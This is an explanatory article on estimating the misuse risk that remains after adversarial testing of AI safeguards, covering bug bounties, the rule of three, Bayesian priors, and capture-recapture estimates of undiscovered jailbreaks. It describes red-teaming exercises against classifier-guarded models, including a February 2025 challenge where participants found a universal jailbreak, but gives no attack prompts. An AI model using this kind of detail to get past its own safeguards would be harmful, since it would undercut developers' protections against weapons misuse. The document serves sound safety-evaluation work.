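# Estimating the remaining misuse risk of an AI model from adversarial testing when attackers are few and unknown

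## What is residual misuse risk, and what does adversarial testing measure?

Residual misuse risk is the expected harm, or the chance of harm, from malicious users that remains after a developer has put safeguards on an AI model and finished testing them. Developers pay people to try to get past those safeguards, usually before a model's release and often afterwards too. They then have to judge how likely someone with harmful aims is to succeed where the testers failed. This judgement matters most for the gravest misuses, such as help with a biological weapon, where one success could be enough to cause a disaster.

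Safeguards are the measures that stop a deployed model from giving harmful help. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Classifiers are separate AI systems that screen users' messages and the model's replies, and block any that look dangerous. Account bans shut out users who keep trying to get harmful help. The hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) also uses identity checks, cash rewards for reported weaknesses and daily patching.

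A bypass is any input or procedure that gets help the safeguards should have blocked. Most of the literature calls this a jailbreak, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes in a 2026 post on Claude Fable 5 as an unusual way of prompting a model to get round its safeguards. A universal jailbreak is one reusable bypass that works for most harmful requests in a category. It matters more than a one-off trick because a serious project takes many requests, and the attacker doesn't have to search for a new bypass each time. The threshold for "most" is a convention. The non-profit FAR.AI, in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), sets it at more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a risk domain. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on classifier defences, applies the label "high-risk vulnerability" only to an attack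 that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions.

Red teaming means asking a group of people to play the attacker. Clymer and colleagues define a red team as people with a paid or other incentive to show a developer, safely, that they can evade its safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues, lists disagreements among practitioners over the definition of red teaming, its goals and the make-up of the teams. In penetration testing, an older practice from computer security, hired specialists try to break into a system within an agreed scope and period and report the ways in that they find. A bug bounty opens the search to outsiders and pays for each valid finding, so the organiser does not know beforehand who will search or how hard. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for bypasses related to chemical,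 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No other frontier developer offers a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an article that Adam Gleave of FAR.AI co-wrote. Adversarial testing covers all of these practices, and the tester pool is the people or automated systems that do the searching.

### Three quantities

Adversarial testing results bear on three easily confused quantities: the number of undiscovered bypasses, the chance that one attacker finds a bypass, and the expected harm over a year.

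A count of bypasses is a poor guide to how easily anyone finds one. FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. It found 448 distinct universal jailbreaks on xAI's Grok 4.5, less than twice the 249 it found on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But finding a working one cost nearly five times as much on Gemini (roughly $278) as on Grok (roughly $58). The number of undiscovered bypasses is harder to estimate than the number found, and it depends on whether two variants of a trick count as one bypass or two.

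A little arithmetic shows why the count and the chance come apart. Suppose that a single try by an attacker hits bypass *i* with probability q_i, and that no try hits two bypasses at once. An attacker who makes k independent tries then finds at least one bypass with probability

p = 1 − (1 − Σq_i)^k

This expression includes the sum of the bypasses' probabilities but not the number of bypasses. If a model has 1,000 undiscovered bypasses, and each try has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting any given one, an attacker with 100 tries has about a 9.5% chance of finding at least one. If the model instead has a single undiscovered bypass that each try has a 1-in-50 chance of hitting, the same attacker has about an 87% chance of finding it.

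The value of p depends on the searcher as well as the model, because the searcher determines the number and quality of tries. FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks on Grok 4.5 yielded 63 universal jailbreaks, while the 500 attacks that experts helped compose yielded 385.

Expected harm over a year also depends on how many people try, how many of those who get past the safeguards go on to do damage, and how much damage each of them does. Clymer and colleagues combine these in an "uplift model," which needs experts to estimate the number of attempts. Other developers' models matter too. FAR.AI points out that an attacker refused by one model can move to the next, so a developer that lowers p for its own model may reduce the harm to society by much less.

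### Attackers whom nobody can sample

A developer could estimate the yearly harm from a common abuse such as spam by counting past cases, but severe misuse has no such record. Shah and colleagues' paper covers only harms so severe that developers cannot wait for them to happen before deciding how to prevent them.

Clymer and colleagues count something as a misuse attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, and they define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Few people are likely to fit that description in a given year, and those who do have strong reasons to hide, so nobody can give the model to a random sample of them and measure how long they take. A developer's own logs help only in part. They can show attackers whom the safeguards caught, and who therefore failed at least on that occasion, but an attacker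 who succeeded unnoticed looks like an ordinary customer. The developer therefore can't directly observe how many attackers there are, how skilled they are or how much effort they make.

By contrast, the developer recruits, pays and watches testers. In the programme that *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes, participants received direct access to the defended model, a set of target questions and the offer of a bounty. Graders compared their results with the answers of a model without safeguards, and counted a response as a success if it earned at least half of that model's score. The record still has gaps, because participants reported their own development time and the researchers excluded queries from users whom the classifiers had refused 5% of the time or less, since those users might have joined for reasons other than red teaming.

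Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, says its community has more than 23,000 red-teamers. Even a pool this large is a sample of people who like jailbreaking contests, not of attackers. Their results are evidence about weapon-builders only if one adds an argument that connects the two groups.

### From one attacker to many

The simplest way to pass from one attacker to a whole pool takes two numbers. Let N attackers each find a bypass with probability p, independently of one another. One attacker fails with probability 1 − p, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

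1 − (1 − p)^N

The table shows this calculation for p = 1%. Its last column gives the largest p that would keep the chance of any success at or below 5%.

| Attackers (N) | Chance of at least one success, p = 1% | Expected number of successes, p = 1% | Largest p for a 5% chance of any success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 | 5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1 | 0.51% |
| 100 | 63% | 1 | 0.051% |

A safeguard that defeats 99 attackers in 100 is thus more likely than not to fail at least once against a pool of 100. To keep the chance that any of them succeeds at 5%, the developer would need a p of about one in 2,000.

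The chance of at least one success and the expected number of successes are nearly equal when N times p is small, but they diverge as it grows. With 1,000 attackers and p = 1%, the chance is 99.996% and can barely rise further, while the expected number is ten and keeps growing with N. The chance of at least one success is the better measure if a single success would be a catastrophe, and the expected number is better if harm adds up across cases, as with fraud.

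Testing can at best help estimate p. It gives no information about N, which has to come from intelligence work, crime records or expert guesses. A tenfold error in N distorts the expected number of successes as much as a tenfold error in p.

The formula also relies on simplifications, such as treating misuse attempts as independent. Clymer and colleagues do the same, and they concede that some of their model's assumptions are false, though they think a developer can make all of them conservative. Attackers who read the same forums are not independent. The formula gives the chance that someone finds a universal jailbreak, but if the first person to find one posts it, the number of successes can jump from one to the whole pool.

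Assuming that all attackers are equally skilled is another simplification, and it can greatly distort the estimate. If one of 100 attackers is certain to succeed and the other 99 have no chance, the average p is 1%, as in the table, but the chance of a breach is 100% rather than 63%. The formula also treats N and p as constant for the whole year, although real attackers and safeguards change.

### Four inferences from a test to a risk

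Shah and colleagues write that human or automated red teaming lets developers quantify how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. The UK AI Security Institute reports one such measurement in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Its experts found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in each of two systems released six months apart, which took 10 minutes of expert time for the earlier system and more than 7 hours for the later one. These times show that the later system was much harder to jailbreak, but they don't give a probability of harm for either system.

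Estimating risk from such a result requires four inferences: from testers to attackers, from tested requests to harmful requests, from the tested system to the deployed one, and from bypass to harm.

Shah and colleagues call it naive to argue that outsiders cannot cause real harm with a model if the developer's own people cannot cause simulated harm with it, because a malicious user may put in much more effort. They propose giving testers an advantage, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a version with looser thresholds. Clymer and colleagues ask that red-team members be more competent on average than novice attackers, have at least the same resources and earn large sums for success. "On average" is a weak condition if a single unusual attacker decides the outcome, as in the example of the 99 and the one. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*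 reports Gray Swan's finding that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, so a short test can overstate the strength of a safeguard that a patient attacker would wear down. Tests can also overstate the risk, since the AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did.

The requests that testers try may also differ from the ones attackers make. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful, to the survival rate in a clinical trial. The survival rate is of interest only as an estimate for a wider population of patients. For jailbreaks, what the success rate estimates is undefined until somebody specifies what counts as success, which distribution of harmful goals is at issue and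 under what conditions the attacker works.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) shows how much results depend on those choices. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without attacks to 18.65% with them, a gap of 7.57 percentage points, whereas an earlier edition reported a gap of 19.8%. The paper cautions against reading this as progress, because the two editions used different systems, prompts, attacks and evaluators. Three of the systems gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. A real attacker would drop a technique that worked less well than asking directly, but a test with a fixed set of attacks keeps using it. The AI Security Institute also found that, within a single category of misuse, models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. A short list of test questions can easily miss such requests.

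The system under test may differ from the one that customers use. Clymer and colleagues make it differ on purpose, because bans would keep interrupting the testers' search. In their main test, the developer only tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty, while a separate team measures how much time an attacker really loses to a ban. The accuracy of the combined figure therefore depends on the accuracy of that penalty. The model itself must also behave in the test as it does in deployment. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* points out that safeguards robust enough at release can cease to be so as new jailbreaks develop. A test of the chat interface also doesn't cover two other routes to misuse that Shah and colleagues list: fine-tuning services, through which customers retrain a model on their own data, and theft of the model's weights,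 the numbers that make up the trained model.

An attacker who gets an answer from a model has not yet caused harm. The AI Security Institute cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because it does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has tried to reflect this distinction in a rating scheme for safeguard bypasses that help with cyberattacks. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* in Tom's Hardware, the scheme scores how serious a bypass is separately from how easy it is to find and use. A bypass scores zero for capability gain if it offers an attacker nothing beyond what existing models or tools provide. The Forum calls version 1.0 a work in progress and advises against relying on it yet.

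Graders can understate the danger of a response as well as overstate it. By the threshold in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a response that earns 40% of the unsafeguarded model's score counts as a failed attack, but an attacker who collected several such responses might learn something useful from them.

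## What follows when no tester finds a bypass?

A clean result, in which every tester fails, doesn't put the chance of a bypass at zero, but it does make high values of that chance implausible. Suppose that n testers work independently and that each has the same probability p of finding a bypass. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, which shrinks quickly as p grows. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time, and they call the largest remaining value the 95% upper limit. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

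upper limit on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so 0.05^(1/n) is about e^(−3/n), which is close to 1 − 3/n when n is large. The upper limit is therefore roughly 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever colleagues claimed a series of more than 30 patients without complications. The rule gives 30% for 10 testers, where the exact limit is 25.9%, and 3% for 100 testers, where the exact limit is 2.95%.

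The 95% figure describes how often the method gives a limit above the true value of p. It is not the probability that p lies below the limit in a particular case, because that also depends on what one believed about p before the test, which this calculation leaves out.

### From testers to attackers

Now let N attackers resemble the testers, in the sense that each independently has the same p. The chance that at least one succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)^N, rises with p, so putting in the upper limit on p gives an upper limit on the chance:

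1 − 0.05^(N/n)

The upper limit on the chance that at least one attacker finds a bypass depends only on the ratio of attackers (N) to testers (n). It stays below 5% if 0.05^(N/n) is above 0.95, which requires n/N to be above ln 0.05 / ln 0.95, or about 58.4. A developer therefore needs about 58 unsuccessful testers for each attacker it expects, or about 298 to hold the limit at 1%.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first test of Anthropic's classifiers of that name, a programme run with the bug bounty company HackerOne. It drew 800 applications, and the researchers invited 405 people. They estimate that 183 of these were active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Testers could earn up to $15,000 for finding a single jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical,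 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They submitted 113 reports, but none contained a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

With n = 183, the upper limit on p is 1.6%. The table shows what this implies for different numbers of attackers.

| Attackers (N) | Upper limit on the chance of any success, after 183 failures | Unsuccessful testers needed for a 5% limit (approx.) |
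|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 58 |
| 3 | 4.8% | 175 |
| 5 | 7.9% | 292 |
| 10 | 15% | 584 |
| 100 | 80% | 5,840 |

The programme can therefore support a claim of "below 5%" against three attackers, but not against four. With a hundred attackers, a breach could still be likely even though none of the 183 testers found a bypass. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $520 per active tester. At that rate, a programme with the 5,840 testers needed to support the same claim against a hundred attackers would cost about $3 million. A large developer could afford that, but would find it harder to recruit 5,840 people who resemble the attackers.

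These limits apply only if no tester succeeded, which depends on the definition of success. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail threshold. Under a looser standard, such as the "more than five of eight" in the later Constitutional Classifiers++ paper, some of these could count as successes. If all nine did, and each came from a different person, about 5% of the active testers would have succeeded, three times the upper limit calculated from zero successes.

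One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to an error in the deployment rather than a weakness in the classifiers, and did not count it. That is reasonable for judging the classifiers, but an attacker who exploits a deployment error does the same damage as one who defeats a classifier. Counting it would give one success among 183 testers and raise the upper limit on p from 1.6% to about 2.6%. For five attackers, the limit on the chance of any success would rise from 8% to 12%. The developer would need about 290 testers in total, with no other success, to bring the limit on p back to 1.6%. A single success missed by a grader would make the same difference, so a claim of zero successes depends heavily on accurate grading.

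### Queries, hours or people

The calculation so far treats each person as one trial. A developer could count queries or hours instead, and the limit would look much smaller. The 183 active testers sent a total of at least 2,745 queries, with each sending at least 15. If 2,745 queries were independent trials, the upper limit would be about 0.11% per query.

The per-query limit is no more reassuring than the per-tester limit, because an attacker also sends many queries. If a bypass is equally likely on every query and testers have sent M queries without success, the upper limit on the chance that an attacker who sends m queries finds one is 1 − 0.05^(m/M). For an attacker who sends as many queries as the average tester, this is again 1.6%. The choice between counting queries and counting testers matters when attackers make more or less effort than testers, or when one kind of trial is less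 independent than the other.

Counting hours accounts for differences in effort between testers, but nobody recorded the hours directly. Sharma and colleagues estimated them by dividing the programme into time slots of equal length and counting a tester as active in every slot in which they sent the system at least one query. The total time is the number of active slots multiplied by their length. This estimate depends on the slot length, because long slots count a single query as a long working session and short ones miss the time a tester spends thinking. They therefore chose the length that best reproduced the hours 69 testers reported in a survey midway through the programme. They paid $50 per response and told respondents that the payment did not depend on the hours they reported.

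Their mean estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's abstract gives only the more cautious figure of "over 3,000 estimated hours". To set the interval, they repeatedly fitted the slot length on 45 of the respondents and checked the predicted total against the other 24. The ordinary resampling interval was so narrow that they had to widen it to a nominal 99.9% before it contained the true total in 90% of the checks. They also warn that respondents may overstate their hours, which would make the estimate too high.

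If testers have failed for H hours and the chance of success per hour is constant, the 95% upper limit on an attacker's chance of succeeding within h hours is 1 − 0.05^(h/H). For 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, the limit is 27% with the mean estimate of H, 37% at the low end of the interval for H, and 18% at the high end. The average active tester worked for about 26 hours, so this calculation treats one person's three months as equal to the work of about 19 different testers. It ignores both what the attacker learns over time and the chance that a single person runs out of ideas.

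Queries are an even worse unit, because one person's queries are not independent trials. A tester with one idea may send a hundred versions of it, and all of them will fail if the idea is bad. The questions also differ in difficulty. In the first programme, only four reports included a success on the hardest of the ten questions, while more than 30 included one on the easiest.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) formalises the effect for harmful requests. It lets the probability of success vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, and distinguishes attempts that each use a newly drawn request from repeated attempts on the same one. If the beta parameters are 1 and 99, the average probability of success is 1%. A hundred attempts on new requests then have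 a 63% chance of at least one success, compared with 50% for a hundred attempts on the same request. After a thousand attempts, the chances are over 99.99% and 91%. The repeated attempts do worse because some requests are very hard, and trying them again adds little. The same arithmetic applies to testers of unequal skill, so a thousand failures by one person are weaker evidence about the next person than one failure by each of a thousand people.

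This problem also arises in testing control systems. Inputs that make a program fail often lie close together, so a system that enters such a region tends to fail several times in a row, while testing that never reaches it produces no failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines what failure-free tests justify when the assessor doubts that they are independent. It uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a few beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate meets a target. The method then finds the most pessimistic conclusion that fits those beliefs and the test results.

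Salako and Zhao found that, counterintuitively, if an assessor starts with too little confidence in a system, a long enough run of tests without a failure eventually lowers that confidence. Such a run fits a very reliable system, but it also fits an unreliable one whose failures come in clusters that the tests happened to miss. They even describe cases in which a few failures would have given more confidence than none. In some of their scenarios, though, assuming independence leads to nearly the same conclusion as the cautious method. For jailbreak testing, the analogy suggests recruiting people with different methods, since twenty testers who start from the same published tricks may explore little more than one would.

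People are thus the safest of the three units to count, but even 183 people may amount to fewer than 183 independent trials. Failures also differ in how much evidence they provide. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that a failure is informative only if the same procedure would have been more likely to succeed against an unsafe model than against a safe one. If a testing campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts that elicits harm from the unsafe model only once in 1,000 tries, and from the safe one half as often, would need about 4,400 failed prompts to provide the same evidence.

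Sharma and colleagues offer some evidence that their testers would have beaten a weaker system. Well-known universal jailbreaks that work on models without classifiers did not appear in the successful reports. A control group attacking a model without classifiers would quantify this. However, the payment rules make the test less informative, because testers earned the bounty for answers with half the detail of an unsafeguarded model's and so had little reason to look for a stronger jailbreak.

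### The demonstration of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack an online system guarded by Constitutional Classifiers. Participants had to get through eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's 2025 post on the classifiers, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with the system and spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two.

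Of the four winners, one had a universal jailbreak, one had what Anthropic considered a borderline case, and two had combined several jailbreaks. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the same count, describes the winners as teams, and reports that they received $55,000 in total. If Anthropic had ended the demonstration after five days, it would have had a second clean result for a system that testers were about to break. Prizes may have helped the testers succeed, since Anthropic announced them only on the third day.

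The results of the two exercises cannot validly be combined, because the two groups did not attack the same system for the same goal. Combining them would give one universal jailbreak among 522 people, and so an upper limit on p of about 0.9%. That is lower than the 1.6% from the first programme alone, even though the added exercise is the one in which somebody found a universal jailbreak.

The first programme tested a prototype that refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical to deploy. The post does not specify which classifiers guarded the public demonstration, but the demonstration was restricted to chemical weapons, as were the updated classifiers in the paper, which raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. If the demonstration used those classifiers, the public attacked a far more permissive system than the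 first programme's testers did.

The tasks also differed. In the first programme, testers had to get answers to ten questions across four kinds of weapon with a single jailbreak, and for most of the programme they could resubmit a report once after hearing which answers had passed. The demonstration had eight questions, and an automated grader gave participants much quicker feedback than a real attacker could expect. Participants could use several different jailbreaks to clear the levels, and Anthropic decided afterwards which of them were universal. The number of successes is therefore four if we count everyone who cleared the levels, two if we count the universal jailbreak and the borderline case, and one if we count only the universal jailbreak.

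The two programmes' participant counts are not comparable either. The 339 are those who passed at least one question. In all, 13,960 people tried the demonstration, in more than 800,000 chats and an estimated 10,000-plus hours. One universal jailbreak is 0.3% of the smaller group and 0.007% of the larger, a fortyfold difference. The larger group includes people who typed a few messages out of curiosity, while the smaller leaves out people who tried hard and failed every question, which biases the success rate upwards. The first programme defined an active tester by queries and blocks, not by success, so its 183 testers don't correspond to either group. The section on bug bounties covers who joins such exercises and how they differ from attackers.

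### The effect of prior beliefs

A Bayesian analysis starts with a probability distribution for p, called the prior, and updates it with the test result. A beta prior with parameters a and b carries as much information as a successes and b failures in earlier trials. After n more failures, the parameters become a and b + n.

Choosing a = b = 1 makes every value of p equally likely beforehand. After testing finds no bypass, p then has a 95% probability of being below about 3/(n + 1), almost the same limit as the rule of three gives. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, warn against taking this agreement as proof that the result is objective. Several priors are meant to express ignorance, and they give very different answers when no events have been observed. Most also imply a 50% chance that p is above 50%, which hardly anybody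 believes in such problems.

In one example, a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the rate of such reactions. But doctors already knew that the old agent caused them in 0.15% of patients, and a prior based on that knowledge lowers the limit to 0.11%.

The next table applies four priors to the 183 unsuccessful testers. The last column averages the chance of a breach over all remaining possible values of p, assuming that 100 attackers share the same unknown p.

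| Prior, expressed as earlier trials | 95% upper limit on p | Chance that any of 100 attackers succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 1,000 | 0.25% | 8% |
| Half a success in 1 (the "Jeffreys" prior) | 1.0% | 20% |
| 1 success in 2 (all values equally likely) | 1.6% | 35% |
| 5 successes in 100 | 3.2% | 78% |

After the same clean test, one assessor would estimate an 8% chance of a breach and another 78%. The table also shows that the earlier limit of 80% for a hundred attackers is not a forecast, because the average chance of a breach is 35% if all values of p are considered equally likely before the test.

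Winkler and colleagues argue against using an upper limit in later calculations for the sake of caution, because it can make the result less cautious. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder came out at 1.8% when they used the rule of three's upper limit for the false-positive rate, and 5.3% when they used the average of their updated beliefs about that rate. Similarly, a developer that takes the upper limit as the risk under its old safeguards will overstate how much the new ones improve on them.

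An informative prior needs evidence, and the evidence on jailbreaks is mixed. The AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in both systems it compared, which counts against a very optimistic prior. Results from earlier versions of a safeguard are relevant only if the new version is similar, and the differences between Anthropic's two exercises show that versions can quickly become dissimilar.

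### Why testing alone can't establish very low rates

Aviation faced this problem decades ago, with a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether any feasible test could show that complex software meets such a standard. They imagined a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing and an assessor who starts with no preference for any failure rate. The chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is then

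t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a thousand hours without failure justify only even odds that the next thousand will also pass without failure. For even odds on a billion hours, the assessor would need to have already observed a billion hours without failure, which is about 114,000 years.

A strong prior can make up the difference, but then the conclusion rests almost entirely on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini describe an assessor who wants to conclude, after only a thousand hours of testing, that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure. To reach that conclusion after a test with no failures, the assessor in their example must have put the chance at 46% before the test began. Other priors that lead to the same conclusion start closer to 50%, so the test raises the assessor's estimate by a few percentage points at most.

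For the first Constitutional Classifiers programme, the formula gives even odds that another 4,720 hours of similar effort would also pass without a universal jailbreak. If the demonstration had used the same system and task, its 3,700 hours would have had a 44% chance of producing one. A clean result of that size didn't make a breach unlikely, so the breach in February 2025 doesn't show that the first programme was badly run.

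Kaur reaches a similar limit for tests made of separate prompts. A clean run through 520 prompts cuts the odds that the harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of nearly 14. The same run cuts the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by less than a quarter. Even 100,000 independent prompts cannot halve the odds once the higher of the two rates is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Nobody has measured the rates for weapons misuse, so Kaur does not claim that they are that low. But if they are, developers will need evidence other than more prompts of the same kind.

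Littlewood and Strigini examined several other kinds of evidence for software, including a good track record, and found that each helped only a little. If a development method has produced n adequate systems out of n, and the assessor had no view beforehand, the probability that the next is adequate is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five successes out of five therefore give only 86%. They also insist that tests must represent real use, because nobody knows how to use a failure rate from one environment to calculate the rate in another.

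Their most practical suggestion is to design the surrounding system so that no single piece of software has to be that reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time told assessors never to assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software, whatever its tests showed, so plants needed separate protection as well. A model developer can similarly add account bans and identity checks to its classifiers, but it can't just multiply their failure rates. Two barriers that each let through one attacker in 100 would together let through one in 10,000 if they failed independently. But Littlewood and Strigini report that separately developed versions of a program tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and an attacker skilled enough to get past the first barrier is probably also better than average at getting past the second.

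## What do repeated findings reveal about bypasses nobody has found?

Testing that finds no bypasses gives a developer little more than an upper limit on the risk. But many testing campaigns do find bypasses, and the number of repeated findings then helps show how many are still undiscovered. If the last thirty reports all describe bypasses that other testers had already reported, the testers have probably found nearly all the bypasses they can. If almost every report describes a new bypass, they have probably found only a small fraction.

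### Singletons and the unseen probability

Suppose testers file 40 reports of successful bypasses, and a reviewer sorts them into 12 kinds. Six kinds appear once, three appear twice, and the other three account for 10, 9 and 9 reports. A kind that appears exactly once is a singleton. Good-Turing estimation, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, uses the singletons to estimate the unseen probability, meaning the chance that the next finding is of a kind not yet found:

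unseen probability ≈ singletons / findings

Here the estimate is 6/40, or 15%.

This works because each of the 40 reports can be treated as if it had arrived after the other 39. Six of them are singletons, so each of those six would have been of a kind not yet seen when it arrived.

The algebra gives the same answer. If each finding independently has probability p_i of being of kind i, then n findings all miss that kind with probability (1 − p_i)^n. The average unseen probability after n findings is therefore

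Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n

while the average value of singletons divided by n is

Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1)

which is the average unseen probability after n − 1 findings. The estimate is thus one finding out of date and, on average, slightly too high. The derivation needs no assumption about how many kinds exist or how common each one is. It does need every finding to come independently from the same unchanging source.

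The 15% is a share of findings, not an attacker's chance of success. If the developer fixes all 12 known kinds, the attackers who would have used them remain, and every later finding will be of a new kind. Dividing the singletons by the number of attempts, including failed ones, gives a more useful figure. If testers needed 2,000 attempts to produce the 40 findings, the chance that the next attempt finds an undiscovered kind is about 6/2,000, or 0.3%. This estimates the sum of the undiscovered bypasses' probabilities, which matters more to an attacker than their number. With the known kinds completely fixed, an attacker who makes 100 attempts like the testers' would have about a 26% chance of finding a bypass.

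If testers find no bypasses, there are no singletons, so the estimate is zero. A developer in this position therefore still needs the rule of three, or some way to learn from failed attempts.

### Estimating the number of kinds

Two teams that search separately can estimate how many kinds exist in total. The method is capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count animals by marking some, releasing them and checking how many of the next catch carry a mark. For bypasses, the formula is

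estimated number of kinds = (A's finds × B's finds) / kinds that both found

Suppose team A finds 20 kinds of bypass, team B finds 15, and 10 of these kinds are found by both. Team B found half of team A's kinds. If B was equally likely to find any kind, its 15 are about half of all kinds, so the total is about 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain unfound.

Software engineers have used this method for decades. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) describes how they give several inspectors the same code or document and estimate the number of faults from the overlap between the inspectors' lists. Later researchers applied the method to users' fault reports after release, but conceded that it gives no information about faults that appear too rarely to be reported. That is a serious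 gap for a developer worried about one determined attacker using one rare bypass.

The estimate also depends on how the teams choose their methods. If a manager tells them to try different methods, their findings will overlap less than they would by chance, and the estimate will be too high. If both teams start with the same published tricks, their findings will overlap more, and the estimate will be too low. If they find no bypasses in common, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

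The statistician Anne Chao devised an estimate that doesn't need separate teams:

estimated number of kinds = kinds found + (singletons)² / (2 × doubletons)

A doubleton is a kind that appears exactly twice. In the example, the estimate is 12 + 36/6, or 18 kinds, six of them undiscovered. If no kind appears twice, a variant of the formula adds f(f − 1)/2 to the number of kinds found, where f is the number of singletons.

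Chao's estimate relies on rare kinds because testers were almost certain to find the common ones, so the counts of common kinds are little help in estimating how many were missed. If all kinds were equally hard to find, the ratio of missed kinds to singletons would roughly equal the ratio of singletons to twice the doubletons. In the example that ratio is 6 to 6, so with six singletons the estimate is six missed kinds. When kinds differ in difficulty, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the expected number of missed kinds is at least what this formula gives, apart from a correction factor of (n − 1)/n. The estimate is therefore a lower bound on average, though by chance it can exceed the true number in a particular sample.

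A combined share of 15% could belong to six undiscovered kinds with 2.5% each, the same share as a singleton, or just as well to 6,000 kinds, each responsible for one finding in 40,000.

### What counts as the same jailbreak?

Both estimates depend on how the reviewer sorts the reports. Suppose a second reviewer decides that four of the six singletons are variants of the three largest kinds. There are still 40 reports, but now only eight kinds and two singletons. The unseen probability falls from 15% to 5%, and Chao's estimate falls from 18 kinds to about 8.7. The table also shows two other plausible decisions.

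| Sorting of the same 40 reports | Kinds | Singletons | Doubletons | Unseen probability | Chao's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 12 | 6 | 3 | 15% | 18 |
| Four singletons join large existing kinds | 8 | 2 | 3 | 5% | 8.7 |
| Two singletons form one kind | 11 | 4 | 4 | 10% | 13 |
| The kind with ten reports splits into ten | 21 | 16 | 3 | 40% | 63.7 |

The model, the testers and the bypasses are identical in all four rows. For the attacker with 100 attempts, the second reviewer's decision alone cuts the estimated chance of success from 26% to under 10%. The unseen probability becomes meaningless when kinds are defined extremely broadly or narrowly. It is zero if every report counts as "a jailbreak," because there is only one kind, and close to 100% if any difference in wording makes a new kind, because nearly every report is then a singleton.

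Fuzzers avoid this problem because a program records which code each input runs and sorts the inputs by a fixed rule. Jailbreaks have no such rule, and reviewers could sort them by wording, by technique, by the safeguard that failed or by the change that would fix them. Sorting by fix is the most relevant to residual risk, because the developer wants to know what will still work after it has repaired everything it knows about. But a developer often learns how much a fix covers only after deploying it. If a patch stops nine of the ten variants in a known kind, the tenth is as useful to an attacker as a bypass that nobody had found. Sorting bypasses into broad kinds therefore lowers the estimate of unseen risk partly because some of that risk is counted under kinds already seen.

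A developer can at least write down the rule for deciding which reports describe the same bypass before reading any of them, have two people apply it separately, and publish the estimate from each sorting. Otherwise, a reviewer who wants the model released can halve the apparent risk by counting a few bypasses as the same when that choice is defensible.

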